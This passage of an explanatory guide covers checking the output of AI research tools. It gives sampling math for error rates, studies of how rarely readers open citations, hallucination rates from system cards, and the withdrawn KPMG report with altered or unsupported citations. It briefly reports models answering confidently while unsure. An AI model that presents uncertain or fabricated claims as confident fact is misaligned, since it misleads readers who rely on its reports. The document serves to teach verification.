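The reverse question is how many true claims a reader has to find before trusting a system. If 5% of a system's claims were false, a random sample of 60 would contain no errors only

0.95<sup>60</sup> = 0.046

or 4.6% of the time. Finding no errors in 60 claims therefore puts the error rate below about 5% with 95% confidence. A convenient shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of claims checked:

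| Randomly checked claims, all true | Error rate, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | Below about 20% |
| 30 | Below about 10% |
| 60 | Below about 5% |
| 300 | Below about 1% |

This method assumes that each claim is drawn independently, though it doesn't assume that there are two kinds of systems. In the earlier example, a system writes 90 perfect reports and ten in which all 20 claims are false. A reader who checks all 60 claims in three of its reports will find no errors about 73% of the time, even though 10% of the system's claims are false. Checking one claim from each of 60 reports is a better way to judge a system, though no sample of claims will show what the reports left out.

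### Whether readers open the sources

Citations can make an answer more convincing without making it more accurate. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed real Google AI Overviews to participants in an experiment with 4,927 US adults. Reference links increased participants' trust in the text and their willingness to share it. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The increase in trust was statistically significant for only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI.

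In March 2024, Ding's team had 303 people ask ChatGPT their own questions, and the team added zero, one or five citations to the answers. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations earned no more trust than one. Unlike Li and Aral, Ding's team found that bad citations earned less trust than good ones. This may be because the bad citations in Ding's study were easier to recognize. The team took them from other people's questions, and participants saw the web address when they pointed at a citation, so it could be obvious that a link was unrelated.

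In Warren and colleagues' experiment, source icons often made no difference to ratings of trust and accuracy, compared with an answer without any indicator. Participants saw only a screenshot, so they couldn't open the sources. The three experiments suggest that citations raise trust somewhat, depending on the topic and the display. None of them gives much reason to think that citations help readers trust correct answers more than wrong ones.

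Readers rarely check an answer's sources. Participants in Ding and colleagues' experiment checked citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or 9.8%. They had less trust in the answers whose citations they checked, but the experiment can't show whether checking lowered their trust or they chose to check answers they already doubted.

Pew Research Center analyzed the March 2025 browsing records of 900 US adults in *Google users are less likely to click on links*. They clicked on a link inside an AI summary in 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many searches are trivial, so not clicking isn't necessarily careless. But the audience is large, since 60% of US adults said in a February 2026 Pew survey that they read such summaries.

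Even people asked to judge an answer's accuracy rarely open its links. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate answers from nine chatbots. ChatGPT's references got the most attention, yet students pointed at only about 22% of them and clicked on about 12%. Average satisfaction was above 4 out of 5 for most chatbots. The study was small, and the chatbots were 2025 versions.

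People describe their own checking habits more favorably. In Warren and colleagues' survey of 1,000 US users, 94.7% said they verified chatbot answers some of the time. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, which found that 66% of employees trusted AI output without checking it. The two figures can both be true if people who verify answers "some of the time" rarely do so.

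A reader also can't assume that an expert has already checked the references. In the *GhostCite* (2026) survey, 39 of 94 authors said they copied reference entries without checking them, and 23 of 30 peer reviewers said they didn't check references thoroughly.

Builders can make answers easier to check. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compared three aids for people looking for known errors in AI answers. People who saw short passages retrieved from the source judged the answers about as well as people with the full document, and faster. A model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer also saved time, but people relied on it too much and missed errors. Explanations can also lead people not to check at all. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), an experiment on ways of displaying a model's uncertainty, one participant didn't verify an answer because the tool seemed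 to "summarize all key information".

### Hallucination rates in system cards

Someone who can't check every claim may look for a published error rate instead. Developers report such rates in system cards, the documents that describe a new model and its test results. The figures are hard to compare because they count different things:

| Model | What the figure counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Hallucinations on OpenAI's internal test | 4.2% |
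| GPT-6 Astra | Wrong answers, as a share of the recall questions it didn't get right | 51% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Wrong answers on a hard test in 12 languages | 12.1% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | False claims | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | Responses with at least one major error | 5.8% |

The 51% for GPT-6 Astra comes from Artificial Analysis' recall test and is more than twelve times OpenAI's own figure of 4.2%. According to 0dev, a site that summarizes technology news, OpenAI changed its figure to 2% after the launch and then back to 4.2%. Fortune (2026) also reports that OpenAI changed some of Astra's published scores. OpenAI's announcement said the scores were "the maximum at any effort", so a customer who runs the model at lower effort may get worse results. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card doesn't always properly explain how OpenAI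 ran the tests.

*Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 12.1% of the time. That rate looks low partly because the model answered "unsure" 55.2% of the time. If the remaining 32.7% of its answers were right, about 27% of its answers other than "unsure" were wrong. For a reader who sees only those answers, 27% is the more relevant error rate.

According to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos 5.1, the model declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5, so it gives more right answers and more wrong ones. In tests of Claude Opus 5, Anthropic found a surprising number of cases in which the model answered confidently although it was unsure. When Claude Fable 5 came out, it ranked first for factual recall on Artificial Analysis' test but 15th for avoiding wrong answers on questions it couldn't answer correctly, according to the news article *Behold Mythos!*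 Its successor, Fable 5.2, still answers about 12% of that test's questions wrongly.

The GPT-5.2 figures, reported by Aigazine, are older but show why length matters. Even if only 0.8% of claims are false, a report with 60 claims has a

1 − 0.992<sup>60</sup> = 0.38

or 38% chance of containing at least one, if the errors are independent.

None of these is the error rate of a pipeline. Many factual tests give a model one short question and have it answer from memory. A pipeline can do better than that, because it can look up a fact the model never learned. It can also do much worse. Suppose that a model misreports 1% of claims when it has the right evidence, but the evidence stage supplies wrong evidence for 8% of claims, and the model repeats it accurately. The share of false claims is then

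0.08 + 0.92 × 0.01 = 0.089

or 8.9%, nearly nine times the rate that a test of the model alone would show. Tests of whole research systems are more relevant, but the survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) warns that results on questions with short, checkable answers don't carry over to long reports. A buyer should ask for the error rate of the complete system on questions like their own, and for the way the seller counted errors.

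### The KPMG report

In October 2025, the consulting firm KPMG published *Total Experience: Redefining Excellence in the Age of Agentic AI*, which combined its annual study of customer experience with case studies of organizations that supposedly used AI agents. In June 2026, GPTZero's *Chasing the Hallucinations* examined the KPMG report's 45 citations. Five accurately identified a real source, 28 probably referred to real sources but had altered titles or other wrong details, and 12 were too vague to trace. GPTZero sells software that detects AI text and false citations, so it has an interest in such findings, but it published its verdict on every citation.

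GPTZero also compared the report's claims with the 33 sources it could match, although it didn't try to verify every claim. Counting its verdicts gives this result:

| | Supported the claim | Partly supported it | Did not support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 accurate citations | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 28 altered citations | 11 | 5 | 12 |

Only one of the five accurate citations fully supported its claim, while 11 of the altered ones did. The numbers are small, but a correct reference clearly didn't guarantee that the source supported the claim. The report said a Japanese railway company was using AI agents, but the 2019 press release it cited didn't mention AI. The source it cited for a claim about a Dutch telecoms company used "agents" to mean human employees.

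The Financial Times verified the findings, according to The Decoder's *KPMG fabricated AI case studies*. UBS, the UK's National Health Service, Swiss Federal Railways and Transport for London disputed the claims about them in KPMG's report. KPMG removed the report from its websites and began an investigation, according to The Next Web's *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1563* (2026) notes that the system used and the extent of AI involvement remain unconfirmed, although news coverage has treated AI hallucination as the cause. GPTZero suspects that the report's writers used an AI research tool and that nobody checked its output, because people don't normally paraphrase one title after another or list a topic as an author. This inference is plausible, but without a trajectory, nobody outside KPMG can tell whether the errors began in a search, in a model's summary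 or in a person's editing.

The withdrawal removed the whole document, including survey results that GPTZero hadn't shown to be false. All 45 citations were in one section, on individual countries, so their faults are weaker evidence against the survey. But there were errors elsewhere too, such as a page that described Sara, a robot assistant at the airline Emirates, as a mobile chatbot that could change flight bookings, which it can't. Readers who don't know what caused the errors can't tell which other parts of a document were produced the same way, so it's reasonable to stop relying on all of it until someone has checked the rest.

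Deloitte corrected and republished a 237-page report for the Australian government and agreed to a partial refund, according to Fortune (2025). South Africa withdrew its national AI policy after reviewers found that at least six of its 67 academic citations were fabricated. Correcting a document can be enough if someone checks all of it, but replacing only the faulty references that critics found would leave the rest as doubtful as before.

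Withdrawing the KPMG report didn't remove its claims from the articles that had repeated them. GPTZero found those claims in trade publications, a major Czech newspaper and answers from ChatGPT and Gemini. Edward Tian, GPTZero's chief executive, calls these "secondary hallucinations". A pipeline that found the same statistic in four of those articles might treat it as well supported, even though all four relied on the same report.

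### Matching the checks to the stakes

Checking everything would take away much of the time that the system saves. *AI-Augmented Research* compares three options: ignoring an answer, trusting it and verifying it. Let a right answer be worth *V*, let acting on a wrong one cost *D*, and let a check cost *k*. If a check always reveals an error, it's worth making when the probability that the answer is right lies between

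*k*/*V* and 1 − *k*/*D*

Below that range, the answer is too unlikely to be right to be worth checking. Above it, the reader can accept the answer as it is. With *V* = 1 and *k* = 0.1, the range depends on the cost of a mistake as follows:

| Cost of acting on a wrong answer | Check if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Between 10% and 80% |
| 4 | Between 10% and 97.5% |
| 20 | Between 10% and 99.5% |

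A reader who thinks an answer is 90% likely to be right should therefore accept it in the first case and check it in the other two. If the penalty for checking is high enough, there is no range of probabilities in which checking is worthwhile. With a penalty of 4 for a wrong answer, this happens when the penalty for checking exceeds 0.8. The reader then follows the abstention rule and uses the answer only if it is more than 80% likely to be right.

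In practice, a reader rarely knows these numbers exactly, but can still follow the same reasoning:

1. **Decide what the answer is for, and which claims would change the decision.** Peer reviewers interviewed for *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (2026) suggested dividing the work in this way, with more effort for the more important citations. For the Norvik answer, the decisive claims are the two headcounts, the years and the group of staff they cover.
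2. **Compare the answer with the question.** This takes seconds, needs no sources and can catch a missing "full-time", so it's worth doing every time.
3. **Choose the checks according to the cost of a mistake.** Someone who is merely curious about Norvik can stop after the comparison. Someone who will present the figure to colleagues should open the staff table, read the notes around it and redo the division. An investor should also look for an independent source, such as a public register, and for facts that the answer omitted.
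4. **Sample the remaining claims at random if the whole report matters.** *A Discipline-Agnostic AI Literacy Course for Academic Research* (2026) recommends checking every reference that a model generated from memory, but only a 25% sample of the data that a tool extracted directly from papers. A fixed percentage can be too little for a short report. If four of 40 claims are false, a random sample of ten will miss all four about 30% of the time. When a mistake would be expensive, it's safer to check all 40.
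5. **If a claim is false, find out why before using the rest.** Check everything that depends on it, then draw a new sample from what remains. If the cause is unclear and the new sample also contains an error, start again from the original sources.
6. **Write down which claims were checked, and against what.** *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of an AI tool for literature reviews, warns that a human checkpoint gives only the appearance of oversight if people click through it. A note such as "800 and 900 confirmed in the staff table, full-time, Germany, 31 December of each year" shows the next reader exactly what they can rely on and what nobody has checked.
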